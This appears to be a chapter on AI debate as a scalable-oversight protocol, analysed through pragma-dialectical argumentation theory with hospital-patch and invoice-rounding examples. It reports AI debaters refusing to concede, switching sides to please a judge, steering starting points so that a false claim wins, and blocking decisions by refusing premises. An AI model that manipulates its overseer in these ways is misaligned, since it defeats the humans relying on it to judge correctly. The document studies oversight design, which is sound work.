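Debate is attractive mainly because the overseer does not have to find the faults when Alice and Bob both argue. In standard debate, however, neither debater can concede. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) relaxes this rule for the critic, an AI system that decides whether to agree with the proposed answer and then argues for its choice. Bob's agreement would settle the matter in a critical discussion, but in oversight it shows only that Bob has no objection left, and the overseer still has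 to decide how much weight to give it.

Bob may also need to do more than doubt. Suppose he finds that the patch deletes all records from before 2010. Under the strict rules, an antagonist may question Alice's arguments but may not assert that her standpoint is false. The philosopher Christoph Lumer objects in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* that such an antagonist can neither point out an error nor contribute what he knows. Garssen's description of the model is less restrictive, because it also lets a party adopt a negative standpoint and try to show that a claim is false. Bob would then be the protagonist of "The patch is not safe" and would have to produce evidence of the deletions. A protocol should keep this discussion separate from the one about Alice's standpoint, because Bob's failure to prove the patch dangerous would not make it safe.

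Making the overseer the antagonist fits the theory best, because the overseer then settles the difference directly with Alice. But the outcome depends on which questions the overseer thinks to ask, and nobody else is there to notice a bad answer. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models could sway the beliefs of both participants and audiences in debates, although people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. The overseer would know from the start that an AI is involved, which might help a little.

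An overseer who acts as the protagonist can use knowledge that the AI systems lack. Suppose the overseer wants to install the patch at night because few doctors use the database then. An AI system might ask what happens in the emergency department at night, which the overseer can answer without reading any code. The system has no claim of its own to defend, though it can still influence the decision through its choice of questions. Making the overseer the protagonist is much less useful for decisions about the code, because the overseer has no view of the code worth defending. A designer could combine this arrangement with a debate. After hearing Alice and Bob, the overseer would give a provisional verdict with reasons, and both systems would question the reasons before the verdict became final.

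### Winning and resolving

According to Feteris, following the rules is enough to resolve a dispute only if the parties want to proceed rationally and are free to put forward, criticise and accept what they like. AI debaters usually meet neither condition, because training rewards them for winning and experimenters often choose their sides.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, represent this goal as a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Such a score discourages concessions. Suppose Bob has refuted Alice's defence, but the overseer has a probability *p* of not noticing. Alice scores 0 if she concedes and *p* on average if she keeps arguing, so she does better to keep arguing whenever the overseer might miss the refutation. A developer could award a score *c* for conceding, and Alice would then concede when *c* is greater than *p*. But she would also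 abandon a correct standpoint if her chance of convincing the overseer were below *c*, which could easily happen when the evidence is hard to follow.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that AI systems could become honest through training if the debate set-up rewards honesty. Supporters of debate therefore do not rely on the systems acting in good faith from the start. The approach works only if honest debaters win before the judges who train them.

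Pragma-dialectics also requires less sincerity than its ideal suggests. Parties are bound by what they say, so they do not need to believe it. Lumer (2012) criticizes the theory for this in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, but the lack of such a requirement is convenient for a debater with an assigned side. David Botting, who has defended the theory against Lumer, explains that someone who uses an argument he does not consider the best is still arguing, though not well.

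Rules can therefore replace some of the missing good will. A judge can make the parties in court answer on time even though nobody expects them to cooperate. The overseer, or a program, can likewise require Alice to answer a question, stop Bob from repeating an objection and record a standpoint as withdrawn. But these rules will not make Alice mention an error report that Bob doesn't know about, or make Bob admit that she has answered him well if the overseer cannot tell whether she has. Holland and colleagues add that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, and may use this freedom to pursue some other aim without breaking a rule or causing a wrong verdict.

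### Agreement and truth

Even perfectly cooperative parties can agree on something false. Lumer's 2006 paper traces this problem to the theory's aim of resolving differences of opinion, and asks why people should want to resolve them at all. He answers that at least one of two conflicting opinions must be false, and false beliefs lead to bad decisions. People therefore need true or at least justified beliefs, which agreement alone does not provide. Galileo's beliefs isolated him from many of his contemporaries, but Lumer thinks people may have to accept such isolation in order to be right.

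If agreement were the only aim, the best method might be one that Lumer borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's caricature of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory, in which a professional mediator secretly finds out which party gives in more easily and then focuses on persuading that one. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst plainly do not want this. They demand arguments, logic and suitable argument schemes, and Lumer concludes that their theory inconsistently mixes two aims, agreement and justified belief. He proposes aiming for justified consensus instead, in which the parties share a conclusion and, ideally, the reasons that justify it. In *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer (2026) still objects that the rules do not tie agreement to standards for justified belief.

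Critical rationalists reply that a discussion is meant only to test a standpoint, not to establish its truth. Lumer rejects the Münchhausen trilemma, the argument behind this view. He argues that it assumes a belief can be justified only by deducing it from other beliefs, when people also justify beliefs by observation and induction.

Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar contrast their theory with Popper's philosophy of science in a passage that Lumer quotes from *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges* (2010). Popper wanted to find true theories, whereas pragma-dialecticians only examine standpoints in light of the parties' own starting points. Siegel and Biro answered in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* that this concedes their main criticism, which is that the rules allow unjustified agreement. Siegel responds to both Garssen and Lumer in *Arguing About Arguing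 With Arguments* (2024).

In the hospital case, Lumer is right about the aim. The overseer wants to know whether the patch is safe, and agreement between Alice and Bob matters only as evidence of that. Courts face a similar problem. Feteris points out that acceptability in a critical discussion depends on the participants, while a judge measures the arguments against the law, a standard outside the discussion. An oversight dialogue also needs an outside standard, such as a test the overseer can run.

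Lumer's alternative would not help the overseer, though. Under the conditions in his 2026 chapter, a deductive argument can rationally convince people only if they know that its premises are true and can easily grasp how the conclusion follows. The overseer needs AI systems because they cannot assess the code this way. A procedure of organised criticism may be the best substitute, provided that researchers check it on questions with known answers. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat agreement as a verdict, but a much weaker reason to abandon the rules.

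Lumer also complains that a party must withdraw a well-founded thesis if it cannot defend it from premises that the other side shares, which he calls "a dictatorship of the ignorant". This complaint is more troubling for oversight, because an AI system that knows more than its overseer could often be in this position. The harm depends on which claim the system has to withdraw. If Alice must give up the correct claim that a patch is safe, the hospital loses some time, but if Bob must give up a correct warning because the overseer cannot follow it, the hospital may install a faulty patch. Designers could require Alice to defend the patch's safety and let an unresolved warning count against installation, but Bob could then block any patch with warnings that nobody understands.

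### Applications of the stages to AI

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, use the four stages to criticise a chatbot. They asked ChatGPT how a child could convince its parents to buy a new smartphone, and it gave a list of persuasion tips. In their view, the answer failed at every stage. ChatGPT did not question the child's position in the confrontation stage or ask about the child's reasons in the opening stage. Its arguments were one-sided, and the standpoint was unchanged at the end. The stages are a useful checklist here, but the example fits them poorly because the child wanted help persuading someone else and had no difference of opinion with the chatbot to resolve.

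Musi and colleagues propose a system that questions its user through four personas, called parrots, so the human is the protagonist. The Socratic parrot challenges starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. They tried one prompt on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. When a child in the dialogue said that all its friends had new phones, Claude's Aristotelian parrot identified an appeal to popularity. Llama used only two of the four personas. GPT-4 Turbo's Eclectic parrot told the child that practical benefits might make a stronger case, which helps the protagonist win instead of testing the standpoint. These few short dialogues cannot show whether people reason better with the parrots, and they include no judge and no question with a known answer.

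Mitchell's *Debating with Robots* applies the stages to a public debate at the Cambridge Union in November 2019 on the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. Project Debater, an IBM system built to debate with people, spoke on both sides, each time with two human teammates. Mitchell places the choice of motion and format in the confrontation stage, along with IBM's collection of about 1,100 short arguments from the public. Project Debater's two speeches, which made five points each, belong to the opening stage. The human speakers dominated the argumentation stage. They referred to the machine seventeen times, and six of those references were to something it had argued. In the concluding stage, the audience voted, and the side that defended AI received 51 per cent.

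Mitchell's analysis shows how much the organisers had decided before anyone spoke. But Mitchell is generous about the opening stage, because Project Debater's speeches already argued for and against the motion and did not establish any shared premises. Mitchell was interested in whether the machine could support human argument, and acknowledges that a single event is a weak basis for general conclusions. The debate could not test whether the stages improve judgement, because nobody can check the answer to such a broad motion and there was no comparison debate with a different structure.

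*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) comes closest to a trial. It describes a website where a person holds discussions with two language models while another model moderates according to pragma-dialectical principles. The moderator had difficulty enforcing the rules about turns, so the developers moved some of them into ordinary software. All twelve people who tried the site agreed that it was easy to use and helped them consider several perspectives. But the person takes part as an equal and does not judge, and the study measured users' impressions, not the accuracy of their decisions.

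Other studies include parts of the design. The system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses formal rules to determine which kinds of reply each sentence allows, and takes account of both speakers' commitments, but its subject is political persuasion. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), human judges rated 100 debates between Llama 3.1 and experienced human debaters, and the model won 51.2 per cent. It generally scored higher than the people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but only equalled them on most measures of substance. The debates followed the Oxford style, with six turns and no separate stage for agreeing on premises. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which AI debaters go through all four stages before human judges.

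## Confrontation and opening: fixing the dispute and the starting points

Before either debater gave a reason, the designer of such a trial would have to decide what the dispute is about, who takes which side and what both may take for granted. These choices can reverse the result, as can be seen with a smaller patch than the hospital's first one.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy also sells supplies to local clinics, and an AI system has rewritten the program that calculates the invoices. Alice puts forward the standpoint that the patch gives the same invoice total as the old code for every valid order. Bob doubts it. The overseer, who cannot read the code, must decide whether the pharmacy should use the patch.

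### What the dispute is about

*A dialogue game for critical discussion* (Visser, 2016) turns the pragma-dialectical model into formal rules as groundwork for software. Visser starts from the simplest dispute, in which one party puts forward one standpoint and the other only doubts it. Pragma-dialecticians call this single and non-mixed. A dispute is multiple if the parties disagree about several related standpoints, and mixed if the second party defends the opposite standpoint.

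Alice could have made the dispute multiple by claiming that the patch is accurate, fast and easy to maintain. Bob might then refute the first claim and lose on the other two, and the overseer would have to decide how to weigh the mixed result. It is easier to discuss each claim separately. Even a single standpoint needs careful wording. If the old code has always overcharged one clinic, a patch that gives the same totals will overcharge it too, so Alice's standpoint can be true even if the program is bad.

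A designer also has to decide whether the dispute covers the reasoning or only the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge assessed only whether the final answer was correct, so a right answer with a faulty derivation should win. That rule would suit the pharmacy, which cares about its totals, but not the overseer with the long proof.

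Vague wording can also lead two debaters to defend the same position in different words. To prevent this, the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had to defend a general premise along with each specific statement, for instance that supersonic airliners had once existed or that they never had.

### Assigned and chosen sides

Many debate experiments assign each debater an answer to defend. The judge then hears a case for each answer, but a debater may have to defend one it would have rejected. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*.

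Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One asks whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

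In part of the experiment, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. The description always conflicted with the model's belief. A model that put duty before revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the described judge would prefer, but rarely switched without a description. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and had instructions to be objective.

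The models debated each question twelve times in each of two formats. In simultaneous debates, neither debater could see what the other was writing in the current round, while in sequential debates the second speaker could reply to the first at once. Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with a version of Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. In both formats, all four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs. Speaking second was also an advantage. In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 sequential debates.

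Carro and colleagues conclude that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but their experiment supports this only weakly. The questions have no correct answers, so nobody can say whether the more persuasive debater led the judge towards the truth. A debater whose belief is common among language models may also have won partly because the judge already shared it. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 per cent of the simultaneous debates, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs played a substantial part. Persuasiveness also differed from quality. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model, it tended to find those against the model's own belief clearer and more relevant.

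If the result holds for factual questions, assigning sides is safe only when the debaters' beliefs are mostly true. Suppose Alice has to defend the patch and Bob has to criticize it. If both correctly believe that the patch is faulty, Alice will be less persuasive, which helps the overseer. But if both wrongly believe that it is sound, Bob will be less persuasive even though he is arguing for the truth.

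Free choice has a different weakness, since a model may pick the side it expects the judge to like. A designer can reduce this risk by having the models choose before they learn anything about the judge. They may then choose the same side, which leaves the overseer without a debate.

There are intermediate arrangements. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer defends its own solution and the critic is free to agree with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings, and in all three the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This arrangement is the closest to a critical discussion, because the critic need not offer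 a rival solution.

Telling a critic that it may agree may have little effect if training penalizes agreement. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and another that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. With both prompts, the critic's reward increased as the judge rejected the solution more often. For the invoice program, it is probably best to let Alice defend a patch she has examined and endorsed, and to reward Bob for accepting it when he should.

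### Who has to prove what

If Bob does more than doubt and asserts that some valid order gets a different total, the dispute is mixed. Both parties then have a standpoint to defend, and each may insist that the other go first. *A Pragmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) describes a sequence of moves that keeps this from going on forever. Bob challenges Alice to defend her standpoint, and she may refuse and challenge him instead. Bob may refuse too, but he cannot challenge her again and can only open a discussion about who should begin.

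Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would settle that discussion by looking at the "pragmatic status quo", the premises that the parties already accept. Whoever challenges it has to begin. In one of their dialogues, a speaker accuses someone of dropping a vase and demands proof of innocence. The accuser should begin, because the accusation challenges what the other person took for granted. In another, a speaker mentions that a train leaves at ten, and the listener objects that the trains leave at odd-numbered hours. Here the listener should begin, because nobody expects a plain piece of information to be disputed.

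A patch is a proposal to change a program that people already use, so by this criterion Alice should begin. An overseer has a better reason for the same choice, as with the hospital's first patch, because accepting a bad patch would do more harm than rejecting a good one. The overseer can therefore announce in advance that the old code stays unless Alice's defence succeeds. If the patch closed a security hole that attackers were already using, keeping the old code might be more dangerous, and perhaps the default should be reversed.

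Alice also has the harder task, which is fair because she chose to make a claim about every order. She needs an argument that covers all of them, while Bob needs only one order with two different totals.

### The starting points for the invoice program

*On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (Krabbe, 2006) lists the tasks that van Eemeren and Grootendorst leave to the opening stage. The parties must agree to argue instead of bargaining or drawing lots. They also choose their rules, roles, logic, permitted argument schemes and accepted premises, and decide how to test each of these in a doubtful case. For the invoice program, a short record could cover the most important points.

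| Matter | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Standpoint | The patch gives the same invoice total as the old code for every valid order. |
| Roles | Alice defends the standpoint, and Bob doubts it. |
| Burden of proof | Alice has it. If the question stays open, the pharmacy keeps the old code. |
| Rounding | Both programs round money half up to two decimals. |
| Valid orders | Quantities are whole numbers. Prices may have three decimals. |
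| Authority on definitions | The pharmacy's written order specification |
| Test for a disputed total | Run both programs on the order and compare the results. |
| Withdrawn concessions | A party must give a reason, and whatever depended on the concession is open again. |

Whether Alice's standpoint is true depends on the entry about three-decimal prices. The overseer doesn't know that the old code adds up the exact prices and rounds once at the end, while the patch rounds each line of the invoice before adding. There is no tax or discount, so if every price had two decimals, each line would already come to a whole number of cents. Rounding would then change nothing, the two programs would always agree, and Alice's standpoint would be true.

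Now take an order with two lines, each for one item at 1.005. The old code calculates

1.005 + 1.005 = 2.010, which it rounds to 2.01.

The patch rounds each line to 1.01 and calculates

1.01 + 1.01 = 2.02.

Alice's standpoint is false if this order is valid. The rounding rule matters less here, because even if both programs rounded halves to the nearest even digit, the patch would round each line to 1.00 and return a total of 2.00, which still differs from the old code's 2.01.

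If the parties had left "valid order" undefined, Bob could present this order and Alice could reply that a valid price has two decimals, because nobody can pay half a cent. Her reply would sound sensible, and the overseer would have no agreed definition to check it against. Similarly, if Bob found no order that the programs treated differently, he could claim that clinics may order half a box. Once the argument has begun, both debaters know which definition would let them win. The overseer can settle the definition beforehand by checking the specification, which allows three decimals because the pharmacy prices some tablets in tenths of a cent.

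This record does not mention refunds, for which "half up" could mean rounding −1.005 to either −1.00 or −1.01. The parties cannot know in advance which premises and procedures their arguments will need, a difficulty Krabbe calls the completion problem. If they argue about a premise during the opening, that argument needs an opening of its own, and so on without end. Krabbe suggests limiting the opening to simple offers that the other party accepts or rejects, and moving later questions about procedures and premises to a "metadialogue", a discussion about the discussion. A reasonable compromise for oversight is to define every term in the standpoint, such as "valid order", during the opening and leave other questions, such as how to round refunds, until they come up.

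### Withdrawing a concession

Under the strict rules, neither party can take back an agreed starting point during the discussion. This stops Alice from conceding that prices may have three decimals and then denying it once Bob has found his order. It also stops the parties from correcting mistakes, as it did when Alice and Bob wrongly agreed that the test system matched the hospital's. Letting a party withdraw a concession for a stated reason, and reopening whatever depended on it, would allow them to correct errors while still preventing most opportunistic withdrawals.

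This requires a commitment store, a running record of what each party has asserted or conceded and may be held to. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls commitments critical to the success of debate, because a debater who describes the world as it is should find it easier to stay consistent. It proposes "effect rules" that specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments.

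*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another way to obtain commitments, called cross-examination. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate, ask whether some proposition is true or false, and bring the answer back into the debate. For example, Bob could ask Alice, when she has no memory of his order, whether a price may have three decimals. She would not know which answer helps her, so she would have less reason to slant her answer. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

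### What debate protocols already fix

Even without an opening stage, designers of debate experiments fix some starting points, most commonly a shared text. In Michael and colleagues' AI debates, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, and they have to quote from it to support their arguments. A program in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels it verified or unverified. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the judge is told not to trust unverified quotations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers factual claims about the wider world, for which no single text is enough, so its debaters must mark their evidence and give each source's URL.

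Such a check shows only that the words occur in the text. The passage may still be misleading out of context, and the text may be wrong. How strict the check must be also depends on the subject. A checker that ignores punctuation might accept "1005" as a quotation of "1.005", which would be a serious error in an invoice, though harmless in a story. Running both programs is a far better test, but few disputes allow a test like that.

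Theoretical work on debate instead fixes how the answers to smaller questions combine into an answer to the main one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, all parties agree on this at the beginning. Suppose they agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds are and do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she relies on. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case he may object that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show it.

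Alice's standpoint about the invoices is as sensitive as a claim can be, because one order is enough to refute it. That sensitivity is acceptable when a machine can compare the totals exactly. Bob still has to find the order, and a random sample of ordinary invoices could easily miss it, so he can use the entry about three-decimal prices to decide where to look.

### When the parties share too little

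Definitions and factual checks cannot settle every dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed hundreds of expert conversations about the risks of AI and found that the opposing sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, and in the debate over AI companions also about definitions and values. They rarely disagreed about current facts, so a program that verifies quotations would have settled very little between them.

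Philosophers call a disagreement deep when the parties lack the shared beliefs, or the shared ways of resolving disputes, that argument normally relies on. The term comes from Robert Fogelin, quoted by Baumtrog as saying that as the context becomes less normal, "argument, to that extent, becomes impossible". Later writers are divided between optimists, who propose ways to resolve such disagreements, and pessimists, who think they are intractable. Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, rejects the common view that deep disagreements differ in kind from ordinary ones because they concern fundamental principles. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, objects to how philosophers have debated what makes a disagreement deep.

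An overseer can leave that question open and ask whether the parties agree on anything that could settle this dispute. Suppose the hospital wants to know which patients should get the last beds in intensive care. Alice would save the most years of life, and Bob would give every patient an equal chance. They may agree on every medical fact and still share no premise that either could use to convince the other. The opening stage is still useful even if the discussion ends there, because the overseer learns that the choice belongs to the hospital's ethics committee. A narrower question, such as which policy would save more years of life, may still be suitable for debate.

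AI debaters could easily conceal a disagreement of this kind because they can argue from almost any premise on request. Alice and Bob might both accept years of life as the measure, although many patients and doctors would not, and the people whose agreement matters here are mostly outside the debate.

The option of stopping also lets debaters avoid the argument. If Bob rejected every proposed premise, the strict rules would free Alice from her burden of proof, but the overseer should not install the patch for that reason. Bob could then block any patch by refusing to agree to anything. The overseer therefore needs the power to impose a definition from the specification, and should stop the discussion only when no such definition exists.

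### Who gains from shaping the starting points

Krabbe also describes the opposite of the completion problem, which he calls the fixity problem. Once the parties have agreed on their premises, logic and tests, the outcome is almost settled before anyone has argued. In a dialogue he invents, Polonius wants to convince Ophelia that dolphins are astoundingly intelligent. During the opening, she accepts that any species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent, and that scientific journals count as authorities. Polonius has read in a journal that dolphins use names, so he has practically won. Ophelia probably saw no harm in either concession, because she was sure only humans use names.

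Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a debate system in which this advantage is a matter of arithmetic. Each AI agent keeps a set of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each a strength from 0 to 1. None can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. With the default settings, the strength of the whole position is

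average strength of the claims × *n* / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of claims. Three claims with a strength of 0.9 give 0.9 × 3/4, or about 0.68. If an opponent reduces one of these claims to 0.4, the position falls to 0.55. If the opponent instead reduces a definition behind all three to 0.4, no claim can exceed 0.4 and the position falls to 0.3 or less. These numbers reflect how Giovannelli and Kent designed their system and do not measure what persuades people. But many real arguments also rest on a few definitions.

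For the invoice program, Alice could propose during the opening that prices have two decimals, "like the amounts on the invoice". If the overseer agreed, Alice's standpoint would be true by definition, and the pharmacy would send out wrong invoices even though the debate contained no fallacies. An AI system that could predict the whole argument could work out which harmless-sounding starting point to propose. The models that Carro and colleagues tested changed sides to suit a judge they had only read about, so they might well choose definitions in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

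The risk is a better reason to design the opening carefully than to omit it. Without an opening stage, the debaters still rely on definitions, and they can introduce them mid-speech, where the judge may not notice. A record of eight entries is much easier to examine than the code. The overseer could take definitions from the specification whenever possible and, before accepting any other entry, ask Bob how the verdict would change if that entry were false. Bob has a reason to look for the answer, since Alice's gain is his loss. If he also overlooks the decimals, the overseer's only protection is the specification.

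## The argumentation stage: attack, defence and moves a machine can check

Suppose the record from the opening stage includes the rule that a valid price may have three decimals. Alice must now defend her standpoint that the patch gives the same invoice total as the old code for every valid order. She argues that both programs use the same prices, quantities and rounding rule.

Bob can challenge the premise of this argument by asking whether both programs use the same prices, or the link by asking whether the same inputs and rounding rule guarantee the same total. Alice has to answer whichever challenge he makes. A computer can check some of her answers, but others need human judgement. An argument can also be so long that nobody knows where to attack it.

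### Checking a premise and its link

*A Computational Model of Pragma-dialectics* (Secades, 2015) turns the fifteen technical rules into diagrams of the kind software engineers use. Under these rules, Alice can defend a challenged premise by finding it among the starting points or by winning a smaller discussion about it, called a sub-discussion. She can also search any source the parties have agreed to consult, such as the pharmacy's order specification. A sub-discussion can lead to further ones, so a single standpoint may rest on a large tree of arguments.

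When Bob challenges a link, the parties test its logic if Alice has spelled out her reasoning in full, and its argument scheme if she hasn't. A program can check the logic if the argument is written in a formal language. Checking a scheme is harder because it depends on critical questions.

Pragma-dialecticians distinguish three main kinds of argument scheme. A speaker can argue that one thing is typical of another (argument from sign), that two cases are alike (argument from comparison), or that one thing leads to another (causal argument). Alice could use any of them to defend the patch.

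| Scheme | Alice's argument | Critical question | Bob's version of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | The patch passed 10,000 test orders, as a correct program would. | Could the sign also occur without the thing it stands for? | Would a faulty patch have passed these tests too? |
| Comparison | A similar patch worked in the hospital's canteen. | Do the two cases differ in a way that matters? | Does the canteen sell anything priced in tenths of a cent? |
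| Cause | The same inputs and rounding rule will produce the same totals. | Could something else change the effect? | Does it matter when each program rounds? |

Software could keep a list of questions for each scheme and stop Alice from moving on until she had replied to those Bob asked. But it could not easily tell a good reply from a fluent evasion. "The canteen handles far more orders than the pharmacy" may be true and sounds like a reply to Bob's question, but it doesn't answer it.

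Once the parties have checked the individual premises and links, a program can work up from the bottom of the tree to determine whether the whole defence is conclusive. A premise or link stands if it passed a check, or if Bob had the chance to challenge it and did not. An argument stands if all its premises and its link stand, and it then supports whatever is above it. A circular argument fails if Bob challenges every step, because it never reaches anything that passed a check.

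A conclusive defence in this sense is only as reliable as Bob's challenges, because the program counts a false premise as sound if he overlooks it. Designers also have to decide what counts as a chance to challenge, since Bob may leave points unchallenged because he has reached his word limit, not because he accepts them.

### A dialogue game with eleven moves

A dialogue game specifies which moves each party may make, when, and with what effect. Visser developed several versions of a dialogue game for critical discussions. The simplest, in *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014), covers a single argument for a single standpoint and has eleven moves across the two parties.

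The protagonist can present an argument, have the parties look up its premise or test its link, retract the argument, or claim victory. The antagonist can accept the argument or challenge its premise or its link. If the premise or link fails its check, the antagonist can declare the attack on it successful. Once the protagonist has retracted the argument, the antagonist can claim victory.

Each party has a commitment store that both can read but only its owner can change. Let *SP* be the set of starting points and *ψ* the standpoint. At the beginning, the stores contain

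Alice: *SP* ∪ {*ψ*}  Bob: *SP*.

When Alice presents a premise *φ*, she adds *φ* and the link *φ* ⇒ *ψ* to her commitment store. If she retracts the argument, she removes both. If Bob accepts it, he adds both to his own store, and Alice can claim victory.

In the shortest game, Alice argues, Bob accepts and Alice wins. Bob can instead challenge the premise. If the premise is among the starting points, he may accept the argument or challenge the link. If it is not, Alice has to retract, and Bob wins. In this version, she loses even if the premise is true and she could easily prove it. Visser left out sub-discussions to keep the foundation simple. The later versions add speech acts, and then chains of reasons and several reasons for the same standpoint.

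The rule for retracting an argument would need to be changed for a longer game, because it removes the premise from Alice's store even if the premise was a starting point. Alice could offer the starting point "prices may have three decimals" as an argument, retract it and no longer be committed to it. This does no harm in the simplest version, because the game ends one move later.

Visser's game also limits each party to one move per turn. A designer could instead let Bob challenge both a premise and a link in one turn and require Alice to answer both in her next. Software could then treat anything he left unchallenged in that turn as accepted. This would make the record clearer, but Bob could no longer return to a premise whose importance he notices later. The original rules let him do so as long as Alice has not successfully defended it.

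Visser intended the game as groundwork for software that helps people analyse written arguments. Its rules specify which moves are legal, and the players must find good ones themselves. The game also relies on some external method to test a link, with ordinary propositional logic as a placeholder.

### Why the theory of inference matters

Secades examined how the parties' choice of logic affects the discussion. In one case, they use propositional logic, which deals with combinations of whole statements such as "if A, then B", and agree on a fixed list of premises. A mechanical procedure can then determine whether the standpoint follows from the premises, so the argumentation stage becomes a calculation and nobody needs to present an argument.

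This is correct in principle, but the debaters would contribute more than it suggests. The best-known procedure, a truth table, has a row for every combination of true and false, so a hundred basic statements require more than 10³⁰ rows. Faster methods exist, but they can also take far too long on hard cases. If Alice presents a proof, a program can check its steps instead of searching for a proof, which may save the overseer an enormous amount of work. In the richer predicate logic, which can express claims about every member of a group, no mechanical procedure gives an answer in all cases, so the parties have to argue anyway.

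Everyday reasoning causes more serious trouble because most of it is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. In Secades's example, John proposes tennis for tomorrow, and Peter replies that the forecast is for rain. John says that online forecasts are unreliable and that the sun is shining, but Peter remembers a sunny day that was followed by heavy rain. Each attacks the other's argument with a new one. The procedure for testing a link does not allow such counterarguments, because it only checks whether the inference has an acceptable form.

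The ban on repeating moves makes this worse. Suppose Alice and Bob have one argument each, and each argument defeats the other. If Alice speaks first, Bob defeats her argument with his, and she loses because she cannot use hers again. Bob would lose the same way if he spoke first, so the result depends only on who begins. Secades concludes that the model of a critical discussion depends on the theory of inference the parties choose, and that its rules need to change before it can handle defeasible reasoning. This matters to overseers because most arguments that a patch is safe are defeasible. A developer could add a rule that leaves the question open when two arguments defeat each other.

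Secades also criticises the strict rule that Bob may not argue against Alice's standpoint. Bob can get round the rule by opening a second discussion as the protagonist, but running two discussions at once is awkward. He can't do this inside a sub-discussion, because the rules allow only one party to defend a standpoint there. Secades would let the antagonist argue directly against the standpoint. The protagonist could challenge that argument in the usual way, but would have to retract the standpoint if the argument survived. Bob needs this right in the discussion of the invoices, because his best objection is an order that gets two different totals.

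### The exchange about the invoices

The order Bob has found has three lines, each for one item at 0.335. The old code adds the prices first and rounds the sum:

0.335 + 0.335 + 0.335 = 1.005, which becomes 1.01.

The patch rounds each line to 0.34 and then adds:

0.34 + 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.02.

If a clinic orders three of the same item on a single line, both programs calculate 1.005 and round it to 1.01. A tester who tried only single-line orders would therefore miss the fault.

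The table shows a possible course of the discussion, with Secades's amendment in force.

| Move | What happens | Alice's commitments | Bob's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The parties have agreed on the record. | The record and the standpoint | The record |
| 1 | Alice argues that both programs use the same prices, quantities and rounding rule. | Adds this premise and its link to the standpoint | No change |
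| 2 | Bob accepts the premise but challenges the link. He asks whether it matters when each program rounds. | No change | Adds the premise |
| 3 | Alice replies that the time of rounding never affects the total. | Adds this claim | No change |
| 4 | Bob presents his order and asserts that the old code returns 1.01 and the patch 1.02. | No change | Adds this assertion |
| 5 | Alice objects that a valid price has only two decimals. The software rejects the move, because the record allows three. | No change | No change |
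| 6 | Alice asks for the agreed test. The programs return 1.01 and 1.02. | Adds the result | Adds the result |
| 7 | Alice retracts her claim about the time of rounding and the link it supported. | Removes both and keeps the standpoint, which now has no defence | No change |

At move 5, the record stops Alice from redefining a valid price. She can remove the entry only by giving a reason to reopen it, and the overseer would then consult the specification, which also allows three decimals.

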